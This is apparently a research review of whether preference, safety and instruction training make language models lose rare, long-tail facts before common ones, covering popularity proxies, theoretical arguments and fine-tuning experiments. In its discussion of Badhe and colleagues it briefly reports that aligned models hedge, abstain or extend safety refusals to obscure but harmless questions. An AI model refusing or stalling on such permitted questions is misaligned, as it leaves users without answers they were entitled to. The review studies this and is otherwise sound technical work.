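# Do Language Models Lose Rare Facts First During Preference and Safety Training?

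## Rare facts, alignment training and what losing them first would mean

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text, and it picks up facts about the world as a by-product. How well it learns a fact depends heavily on how often that fact appears in the text. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, and Emma Lehmer, an American number theorist, was born in Samara, Russia. Obama's birthplace appears in biographies, encyclopaedias, quizzes and years of news reports about the false rumour that he was born abroad. Lehmer's appears in an encyclopaedia entry, some obituaries and any websites that have copied them.

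A gap of thousands to one between two such facts is not unusual. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as roughly following a Zipfian distribution, in which a few facts occur very often and most occur rarely. In the textbook form of Zipf's law, the top item is mentioned ten thousand times as often as the item ranked ten-thousandth. Researchers use the terms rare or long-tail for facts with only a handful of mentions in the training text, such as Lehmer's birthplace.

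After this first round of training, companies usually train a model further before releasing it, to make it follow instructions, give answers people like and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have not settled whether this further training damages the model's recall of Lehmer's birthplace before its recall of Obama's, and few studies examine the training and the rarity of facts together.

### The stages of training

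Pretraining comes first. The model processes an enormous body of text, split into short pieces called tokens, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that it better predicts each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model holds almost all the knowledge the finished product will have, but it is awkward to use. It may answer a question, or it may continue with four more questions, because web pages contain lists of questions.

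Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on example prompts paired with written answers. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives the standard loss as the negative log-likelihood of the completion C given the instruction I, or −log p(C | I), which falls as the model assigns the written answer a higher probability. SFT can use few examples. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for the SFT stage of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3.

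Preference training replaces the written answer with a judgement. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) that reproduces their choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)). Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, and the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Without some restraint this step often yields models that output nonsense, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so developers add a penalty for drifting too far. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*,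 write the resulting objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here π is the distribution over answers of the model in training, and π_ref is that of the model before reinforcement learning began (normally the SFT model). D_KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the ranked pairs themselves, without a reward model.

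Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and, in many recipes, to admit ignorance. Developers often combine it with other training steps. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more helpful of two replies in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful of two in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They then trained preference models on both sets together. InstructGPT had no harmlessness training of this kind. Anthropic's assistant and InstructGPT both count as aligned models, a term that covers a base model after any mix of instruction tuning, preference training and safety training, so a finding about one mix may not hold for another.

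These later stages use very little text. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tried replaying pretraining text during RLHF on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They estimated that a sample four times the size of their RLHF data covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, which implies that the pretraining text was about 40,000 times larger than the RLHF data. A dataset that small might mention Obama but almost certainly won't mention Lehmer. If alignment training harms the Samara fact, it does so through updates about other things, and no mention of Samara appears in the training data to repair the damage.

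### Measuring rarity

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took the direct approach of counting the pretraining documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. They found that a model's ability to answer was related to that count. For Lehmer, the relevant documents are those that mention both her and Samara. A plain text search for "Lehmer" would also find documents about her husband and father-in-law, who were mathematicians too. To resolve such ambiguity, Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking, in which software decides which person or place each name refers to.

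Counting how often a fact appears in training text is laborious at web scale, and for many models it is impossible because the developer has not released the text. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject, reasoning that people write more about what they look up. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions and is now a standard test. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) takes page views to be roughly proportional to frequency and uses PopQA to find the popularity above which a model answers 60% of questions correctly. This threshold falls as models grow, roughly along a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. The tail therefore begins at a different popularity for each model, and a large model may know facts that are too rare for a small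 one.

Link counts are the other common proxy for how often an entity appears in the pretraining text. *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information* (2020) groups entities by how many times Wikipedia pages link to them, in bins from 1–10 links to more than 1,000. Below, "popularity" means page views or link counts, used as a proxy for that frequency.

The proxies agree with one another only weakly. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares links within a graph of facts, 2024 page views, and mentions in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, is 0.31 between links and mentions, 0.35 between page views and mentions, and 0.24 between links and page views. ESPN and Dell Technologies have many links in the graph but occur only once each in the sampled text. Some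 of this mismatch must be sampling noise, since 200,000 articles are a small fraction of what a large model trains on and ESPN is not rare on the web. Page views can also mislead because interest in a subject can surge after the model's training data ends. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts only views from before that point, and gives Greenland as an example of such a surge.

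A deeper problem is that page views measure interest in a subject, and a famous subject can have obscure facts attached. Obama's page gets heavy traffic, yet few documents name his school basketball coach. *LMEnt* (2025), which provides annotated pretraining data and models for tracing where knowledge comes from, reports that accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of text passages mentioning subject and answer together than with the subject's page views. Studies that sort facts by page views therefore put some of them in the wrong group, which tends to understate any difference between common and rare facts.

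### What "first" could mean

Suppose a test has 100 questions about famous people and 100 about obscure ones and, for simplicity, that alignment training never turns a wrong answer into a right one. The figures below are invented.

| Correct answers | Base model | Halfway through alignment | Aligned model | Points lost | Share of known facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 80 | 79 | 72 | 8 | 10% |
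| Obscure people | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 40% |

The model loses eight percentage points on famous facts and four on obscure ones, but relative to what the base model knew, the loss on obscure facts is four times as large. The model also loses obscure facts earlier. It loses three of the four points in the first half of training, while seven of the eight points on famous facts are lost in the second half. A paper could report any of these three measures as the order in which facts disappear, and a reader who saw only the percentage points would conclude that the hypothesis was false.

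A drop in percentage points measures how many more replies will go wrong, but it is a poor test of how fragile rare facts are, because a model that answered only 10% of rare-fact questions correctly cannot lose more than ten points. A similar effect appears in pretraining, where *LMEnt* reports more forgetting, and more learning, among frequent facts than among rare ones between successive checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. The model probably forgot more of the frequent facts because it had learned more of them.

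The share of known facts lost corrects for this, and it is the measure that best fits the claim that rare knowledge is more fragile. But it is calculated from a small number of rare facts. If only ten count as known, one lucky guess is a tenth of the total. Lucky guesses are common among rare facts, since "Moscow" will be the right birthplace for a fair number of Russian-born mathematicians. If the base model guesses correctly and the aligned model guesses differently, the result can look like lost knowledge even though neither model knew the fact.

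If "first" means earliest in training, testing the claim requires scores from several points during training, because a single check can mislead. Lin and colleagues tracked their model through RLHF and saw translation and reading comprehension fall as the reward rose, while scores on commonsense questions rose before they fell. An early check would have shown only the improvement in commonsense. None of those scores measured rare facts, but scores on rare facts could also rise before falling.

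### Erased, out of reach or withheld

Forgetting means that a model answers a question correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it, whatever the cause. If the base model correctly answered "Samara" and the aligned model does not, that counts as forgetting. One possible cause is erasure, meaning the updates have changed the weights so much that no prompt will produce "Samara".

The model may also still store the fact. Researchers call a fact encoded if the model produces it in at least one favourable context, for instance when completing the first line of Lehmer's obituary. Recall is harder, because the model must produce the fact in reply to an ordinary question. Badhe and colleagues describe rare facts as prone to being encoded but not recalled. Retrieving them may require prompts that closely match the wording of the training text, and a small change in wording can make retrieval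 fail. They add that common sampling methods discard low-probability tokens, which may include the right answer to an obscure question.

The remaining possibility is abstention, in which the model could give the answer but does not because training has made "I don't know", a hedge or a refusal the more probable reply. The reply alone does not identify the cause. A model that declines to name Lehmer's birthplace may have lost the fact, or may have kept it and learned to decline questions about little-known people. A confident wrong answer such as "Moscow" rules out abstention, but the fact could be either erased or out of reach. The cause matters because changing the prompt or the refusal data can recover a fact that is out of reach or withheld, whereas an erased one needs retraining or an outside source.

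### The hypothesis and the works behind it

Badhe and colleagues most clearly state the idea that alignment training harms rare knowledge. They argue that RLHF imposes an "Alignment Tax" on rare facts because developers train the reward model on a small, high-quality dataset that leans heavily towards well-known material. They say the language model then learns to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, since wrong answers lower its reward, or adopts a generic style that omits rare details. They add that heavy instruction tuning can worsen calibration on rare facts (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), and that models extend safety refusals to obscure but harmless questions. Most of these effects involve withholding facts, and in this passage Badhe and colleagues do not argue that RLHF erases them. Nor do they say whether accuracy on rare facts falls by more points, by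 a larger share, or sooner than accuracy on common ones.

None of the seven works it cites measured whether a model lost more of its rare facts than of its common ones after alignment.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on 33,000 prompts and published a breakdown by type of task, in which 45.6% asked for generated text and 12.4% were open questions. The topics may well have been mostly familiar, but we cannot tell that from a breakdown by task. The bias that Xiao and colleagues analyse concerns opinions. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that only maximises reward will always give the majority's answer, and the penalty in the formula above does not fully remove the distortion. A rare fact is different from a minority preference, because a rater who checked the birthplace would choose Samara. The analogy works only where raters and the reward model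 cannot tell Samara from Moscow, which is plausible but would need its own test.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provide the evidence for a generic style in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and found that models trained with RLHF varied their outputs much less than SFT models did. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. When a question has one correct answer, a lack of variety is a fault only if the repeated answer is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues mention that InstructGPT sometimes gives long, hedging answers, but to simple questions.

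For calibration and refusals, the survey relies on Lin and colleagues and on *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, by Peng, Li and colleagues. Lin and colleagues tested commonsense questions, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Reading-comprehension tests supply the passage that contains the answer, so they require little stored knowledge, and the same is true of most of the tests on which InstructGPT fell behind GPT-3. Lin and colleagues also compared the RLHF model with the SFT model, which hides any damage done by SFT itself. Peng and colleagues did not use RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 52,000 answers written by GPT-4 and judged the result by human votes, GPT-4's ratings and word overlap with reference answers. The survey by Casper and colleagues gives better support for the calibration claim. It reports OpenAI's finding that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration on question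 answering, but gives no separate figure for rare facts.

Bai and colleagues come closest to answering the question. Small models did worse after RLHF training, while the larger ones, at around 13 and 52 billion parameters, beat their base models on every general language test except TriviaQA, which asks for facts from memory. This suggests that the training may affect factual recall differently from other abilities. But the comparison has no breakdown by popularity, and trivia writers favour subjects that players have a chance of knowing, so the test is much more about well-known people like Obama than obscure ones like Lehmer.

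## Why rare facts might be more fragile: the theoretical arguments

Few comparisons sort facts by popularity, so the idea that alignment training hurts rare knowledge first has relied on arguments about how models store and retrieve facts. Four recurring arguments locate the damage in different places, and the last implies that some rare facts may be safer than famous ones.

### Thin margins

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. When only two answers are in contention, the probability of the right one depends on its lead over the rival, m:

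$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

This lead is the fact's margin. Suppose "Samara" leads "Moscow" by 0.5 logits on a question about Lehmer, and "Honolulu" leads "Chicago" by 4 on one about Obama. Samara then has a probability of 62% to Moscow's 38%, and Honolulu has 98%. If training on other topics raises the rival's logit by 1 in both cases, Samara's margin drops to −0.5 and its probability to 38%, so Moscow becomes the most probable answer. Honolulu's margin drops to 3, and its probability is still about 95%.

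These figures are invented, but they illustrate the argument. Facts that appear often in pretraining end up with wider margins. Alignment training then shifts logits by similar amounts for rare and common facts, because the shifts are a side effect of learning something else. The facts with the narrowest margins therefore flip first.

Researchers have good evidence that frequency widens margins. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares six checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, and reports that the probability of correct recall rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 mirrored pairs of people and continued training three models on text that mentioned one association more often than its competitor. The greater the imbalance, the more each model preferred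 the more frequent association, although the effect was about ten times stronger in Ministral-3 than in Llama-3.2. Frequent facts also resist contradiction better. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that the more often an entity and its answer occurred together in the training text, the smaller the maximum influence a passage in the prompt could have on the model.

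The assumption of equal shifts is less certain. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tracked the margins of individual facts in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, counting a fact as forgotten when its margin fell below zero. They made small changes to the weights and built a linear approximation of how each margin responded. It predicted the effects of further small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five forecasts of forgetting based on it failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the approximation. A simplified formula for the risk of forgetting failed only on facts whose sensitivity changed during training by more than their original margin, and even most of those facts survived. A small margin therefore raises the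 risk of forgetting but does not by itself determine which facts are forgotten.

A small push in the right direction also corrects a fact that the base model gets narrowly wrong. Thin margins therefore predict gains as well as losses among rare facts, and accuracy on obscure questions could stay flat while many individual answers change.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that bears on the prediction, though it didn't test alignment. After an instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B was trained further on 52 million tokens from the ChemPile dataset, its loss on 50,000 of its earlier instruction examples rose most on the text that had been least familiar to the base model. That fits the argument, but the examples were whole replies rather than facts, and text can be hard to predict for reasons other than rarity.

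The other result points the opposite way. Compression shrinks a model by storing its weights at lower precision or deleting some of them, which should change answers with thin margins first. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 methods to three models and sorted the results by the popularity of the facts. Mild compression preserved well-known, middling and obscure facts at similar rates. Overall, well-known facts kept a smaller share of their original accuracy than obscure ones, though the pattern varied with the model and the method.

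This is evidence against the argument, but it isn't decisive. All three models had already gone through instruction tuning, so their most fragile facts may have disappeared before the experiment began. The share also compares total accuracy before and after, so lucky new answers to obscure questions can hide losses. A bigger problem for the argument would be if the rare facts a model does get right have fairly large margins, which is possible because a model may know only 10% of the obscure answers but know those well.

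### Prompts the penalty does not cover

The penalty for drift in RLHF looks like a safeguard for old knowledge. Writing the prompts into the objective shows where it applies:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The training objective is an average over D, the set of training prompts. If D doesn't include "Where was Emma Lehmer born?", that question adds no reward or penalty. Training still changes the weights that produce its answer, because they also produce the answers to prompts in D. The probability of the correct answer, Samara, could fall from 62% to 38% without changing the objective's value.

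D covers only a small part of what a model knows. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 distinct prompts, which must have missed many famous facts as well as nearly all obscure ones. This lack of coverage harms rare facts more only if the famous facts that D misses are safer for some other reason. For example, prompts about similar people might protect Obama's birthplace indirectly, or its wide margin might mean that it needs no protection.

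Ouyang and colleagues found the general problem in 2022, when RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests. They called this drop an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing pretraining text into RLHF training. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
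| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, commonsense (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

They had also tried the simpler fix of a stronger penalty. On the smallest model, they used the pretrained GPT model as the reference and raised β to 2.0, 100 times its usual value. The scores still did not recover, and the reward dropped sharply. We would expect this from the argument, since a larger β constrains the model more tightly on the same prompts and adds no new ones.

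The mix that worked added a further term to the objective:

$$+\;\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

This rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, and γ (set to 27.8) controls the strength of the reward. Ouyang and colleagues drew that text at random, using eight passages for each of 256,000 training episodes, or about two million passages in all. Random drawing protects facts in proportion to how often they appear. If one passage in 10,000 mentioned Obama's birthplace, about 200 of the two million would reinforce it. If one in 100 million mentioned Lehmer's, the chance that any of the two million would reinforce it is about 2%. Badhe and colleagues describe the same imbalance in pretraining, where a fact's expected contribution to the updates is proportional to its share of the text. Passages about other mathematicians might still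 help the model retain Lehmer's birthplace indirectly, because they exercise the same general route from a name to a birthplace.

The main objection is that penalizing drift on the training prompts may also limit forgetting on other prompts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. At equal performance on the new task, the model lost much less of its old ability on unrelated benchmarks with reinforcement learning, even with no explicit penalty for drift. A model's drift on the new task's prompts predicted how much it had forgotten elsewhere, explaining 96% of the variation in a toy image task and 71% in the language models.

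Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They taught models new facts by supervised fine-tuning, with and without a drift penalty calculated only on the training batch. Accuracy on old facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points without the penalty and about 2 with it.

These results are hard to reconcile with InstructGPT's failed fix, and they weaken the claim that unprompted facts have no protection. But they provide little evidence about rare facts, because Shenfeld and colleagues used general benchmarks, and Kaplan and colleagues tested only old facts that the model had answered correctly under every prompt they tried. Those facts are the least likely to have thin margins. Developers still rely on such penalties. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability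 Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower one that restrains only the distribution over correct answers. To protect the fact about Lehmer, someone would still have to supply the question and a way to check the answer.

### The generic-answer shortcut

A model can also keep a fact but learn to ignore the part of the question that would retrieve it. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) consider questions such as "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", which contain two clues. The name helps the model retrieve whatever it stored about Wallock, while the word "occupation" suggests common occupations, among which "actor" is a good guess. Transformers, the networks behind these models, use a mechanism called attention to weight each part of the prompt.

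Ghosal and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer. They define a fact's salience, S, as the score the model gives the correct answer based on the subject's name alone. The formula is S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s), where φ(s) and φ(a) are the vectors for the subject and the answer, and W is the matrix in which the model stores associations.

1. Salience grows with frequency. After one pass through the pretraining text, a fact that appeared n times has a salience of at least a constant times n, provided that the weights stay within bounds and the subject does not appear too often in other connections.
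2. The model answers wrongly if attention to the name falls to c/S or below, where c is a constant. With c = 1, a fact of salience 10 survives until attention to the name drops to 0.1, while a fact of salience 2 fails at 0.5.
3. Each fine-tuning example moves attention towards whichever clue does more to correct the model's current error. If the model stores little under the name, attention moves to the question's wording.
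4. Every question of that type shares the wording, so the shift lowers attention to all subjects, including those that never appeared in fine-tuning.

The third and fourth steps make up the central theorem. Fine-tuning on poorly stored facts teaches the model to ignore names, and according to the second step, it then loses other poorly stored facts first. This can happen without any change to W, so the lost facts would still be stored but inaccessible.

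To check this in real models, Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets from PopQA. Every answer in both was "USA", "soccer" or "actor", but the questions in one set were about popular subjects and those in the other were about obscure ones. They tested the models on questions with different answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap appeared as less popular questions were included. Llama-7B also paid less attention to the subject's name after training on obscure subjects, as the theory predicts.

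The effect was similar on fuller datasets. Models fine-tuned on the better-known half of the data scored higher than those fine-tuned on the lesser-known half, by 6 points on PopQA, 4 on EntityQuestions (another set of questions about Wikipedia entities) and about 7 on the history questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Using the base model's loss as a proxy for popularity, the gap on MMLU was 5.8 points for Llama-7B and 9.3 for Mistral-7B.

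Ghosal and colleagues compared two kinds of fine-tuning with each other, so the gaps between them do not show how many facts the base model lost. Even the model trained on obscure subjects did better than the untuned model, which scored 20.1%, presumably because tuning taught it the question format. A reasonable number of familiar examples also seems to prevent most of the harm, since training on a random half of the data did only slightly worse than training on the popular half.

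This matters for alignment because Badhe and colleagues' case assumes that alignment data leans heavily towards well-known material. If they are right, the theorem implies that attention to names will rise and rare facts will benefit. The shortcut can explain a loss of rare facts only where the training examples ask about things the model barely knows. That could easily happen in supervised fine-tuning, when people or a stronger model write the answers. The theorem does not cover preference training, which ranks answers instead of supplying one.

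### Limited capacity and overlapping storage

A model has a fixed number of weights, so new facts might displace old ones. Kaplan and colleagues note that a simple capacity limit would cause broad damage that grows with the number of stored facts. Predicting that rare facts go first requires the further assumption that the weakest memories are lost first. The argument also assumes that alignment training adds a lot of new information, but alignment uses so little text that a lack of capacity seems an unlikely cause.

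Similar facts can interfere with each other even when a network's memory isn't full. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the representations overlap, which researchers call superposition. Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the representations of rare features overlap with others more than those of frequent features do, so updates to other things easily disturb them.

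Kaplan and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. They treat the model as a memory that links a key (its internal representation of a subject) to an answer. Teaching it that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two keys. Adding up many such pushes gives

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{V/d}}\right)$$

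Here m is the old fact's margin, η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions, and V is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. Because g is a decreasing function, forgetting becomes less likely as the margin widens and more likely as V grows.

The two influences can have opposite effects. Obama's margin of 4 is eight times Lehmer's 0.5. Because the formula uses the square root of V, Obama's birthplace becomes as vulnerable as Lehmer's if its accumulated overlap is 64 times larger, for instance with a typical overlap of 0.8 against 0.1. Kaplan and colleagues intend the formula to predict which facts are more vulnerable rather than exact probabilities, but it allows a rare fact with few neighbours to outlast a famous one. When they tested whether capacity or overlap explains forgetting, new facts about random identifiers caused almost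 no forgetting, whereas facts about city-like names caused a lot.

It is less clear whether real rare facts have few neighbours. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes niche subjects such as the Cod Wars and the Battle of Talas as less interconnected in the training text than famous ones, but they may still overlap with other subjects inside the model. Unlike a random identifier, the name "Emma Lehmer" resembles thousands of others. A model that knows little about her may represent her as a generic mathematician, close to many others, so updates about any of them could also affect what it knows about her.

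Overlap also makes it harder to tell which facts disappear first. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes models that learned invented biographies and were then trained only on new facts. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered without further exposure to them, and later declined slowly. A small model of memory reproduced this pattern when keys shared structure, the new answers lay close together, and the model normalised its internal values. Refusal training also pushes many different prompts towards similar replies, so it could conceivably cause a similar dip, though the experiment did not include refusals. A researcher who tested recall during such a dip would count facts as lost that the model was about to recover.

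## Controlled fine-tuning experiments on known and unknown facts

Controlled fine-tuning experiments can test some of these arguments directly. Researchers record which questions a model answers correctly, fine-tune it on chosen examples, and ask the same questions again. Because they control the training data, they can trace forgetting to particular data. The experiments below address the part of the question about forgetting. Almost all of them use only supervised fine-tuning, and most sort facts by how reliably the model answers, not by how often the facts appeared in pretraining.

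### Sorting facts by reliability

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced SLiCK, a sorting method that later work has borrowed. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, each question in the EntityQuestions set using ten different prompts. Each prompt began with four randomly chosen worked examples of the same kind of question. For every prompt they recorded the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to define four categories.

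| Category | Condition | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer correct under every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer correct under some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, but a sampled answer sometimes is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
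| Unknown | No answer correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The categories are only a rough guide to rarity. Frequent facts have wider margins, so most of them should fall in the better-known categories, but prompt wording and how easily an answer can be guessed also affect the classification. A model that had stored nothing about Scott McGrew could still guess "journalist" once in 160 samples, and the fact would count as WeaklyKnown.

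### Learning new facts damages old ones

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on question sets of a fixed size, varying the share of Unknown examples, and tested it on questions outside the training set. The model learned the Known examples quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped at that point, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and test accuracy had dropped. The drop grew with the share of Unknown examples.

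A simple regression captured the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and each N is the number of examples of that type that the model had learned so far. The formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy. For a model that has learned its whole training set, the formula predicts a test accuracy of about 44% if every example was Known and about 36% if half were Unknown. Learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model give wrong answers about who founded a company. This fits the generic-answer theorem, in which poorly stored training examples make a model rely less on names.

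Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model still answered then stayed at 61.8% however long training lasted, whereas with the original answers it fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. But the relabelling suppressed some correct answers as well as preventing errors. The model answered only 59% of questions at its best point in training, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% without the relabelling.

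### Which parts of the training cause the loss

Kaplan and colleagues recreated the experiment with open models to test whether this loss is avoidable. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. The facts covered four relations: the country a place is in, a country's capital, a creative work's language and its country of origin. They then tested the model on HighlyKnown facts left out of training.

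The model learned the question format in the first pass or two, and accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%. As the model learned the Unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%, then levelled off once nearly all of them had been learned. A second model, trained only on the 8,000 known facts, stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop.

Self-distillation, used as a penalty on drift, was the most effective remedy. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a frozen copy, and then penalised departures from the copy's answer probabilities while training on the full mixture. The model still learned 93% of the new facts and ended with 91% accuracy on the old ones. Restraining the weights was much less effective. Weight decay, a penalty on moving away from the saved weights, and LoRA (which trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights) all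 left held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%.

They also tried freezing parts of the network. When they updated only the attention layers, the model kept 93% of the old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, which previous research has identified as a main store of facts, the model learned 94% of the new facts and forgot as much as it did under ordinary training. Updating parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between. Across these variations, the model forgot more old facts when it learned more new ones.

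The damage also depended on how closely the new facts resembled the old ones, and Kaplan and colleagues measured by how much. With a million invented places, each assigned to a real country, names built from pieces of real ones (like Bergadena) cost the model 39 points on real places, and random codes (like Loc_fcfb46ee) cost it no more than four. Two intermediate sets, in which codes replaced one or two pieces of each name, showed that the effect is gradual:

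| New entities (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities inside the base model | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Names built from real place names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarity figures are cosines between the model's internal representations, measured before fine-tuning. In a separate test with a million facts, changing the countries to invented names or codes made almost no difference. The steady rise with similarity strengthens the overlap argument. Alignment data contains ordinary names, not codes, so it falls at the harmful end of the scale. However, it introduces far fewer new facts than the largest of these experiments.

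### A test with ordinary instruction data

Because real instruction data rarely consists of isolated facts, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Another language model picked out the examples that contained factual knowledge and turned that knowledge into short questions. The final test used 229 held-out questions that the base model had answered reliably.

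| After five passes | Held-out facts correct | Change from the peak (86.9%) | Change from the start of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

The 7.4-point loss is measured from the peak that the ordinary run reached after three passes. The fine-tuned model answered 182 of the 229 questions correctly, compared with 188 for the base model, and that difference could be noise. The stronger evidence is that the number of correct answers rose to 199 during training and then fell by 17. Developers who checked only the beginning and end of training would see almost no change.

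Ratings of the model's general answers did not reveal the drop in factual accuracy either. The ordinary run got its best score for answer quality after four passes, when accuracy on facts had already fallen to 80.3%. This experiment is the closest of the group to real alignment training, but it covers only the SFT stage.

### What happened to the weaker facts

The main experiments and the Alpaca test held out only HighlyKnown facts, so we can't tell from the 15-point loss whether models lose rarer facts first. Kaplan and colleagues tested the weaker categories in an appendix, which is the closest this literature comes to a direct test.

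In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43% under ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell by about 13 points to 80%. Relative to starting accuracy, the weaker facts lost about a third and the HighlyKnown facts about a seventh. Results were similar in two larger models. MaybeKnown accuracy fell from about 63% to 45% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 68% to 49% in Qwen2.5-7B, while HighlyKnown accuracy fell 11 or 12 points in each. Self-distillation prevented most of the loss in both categories.

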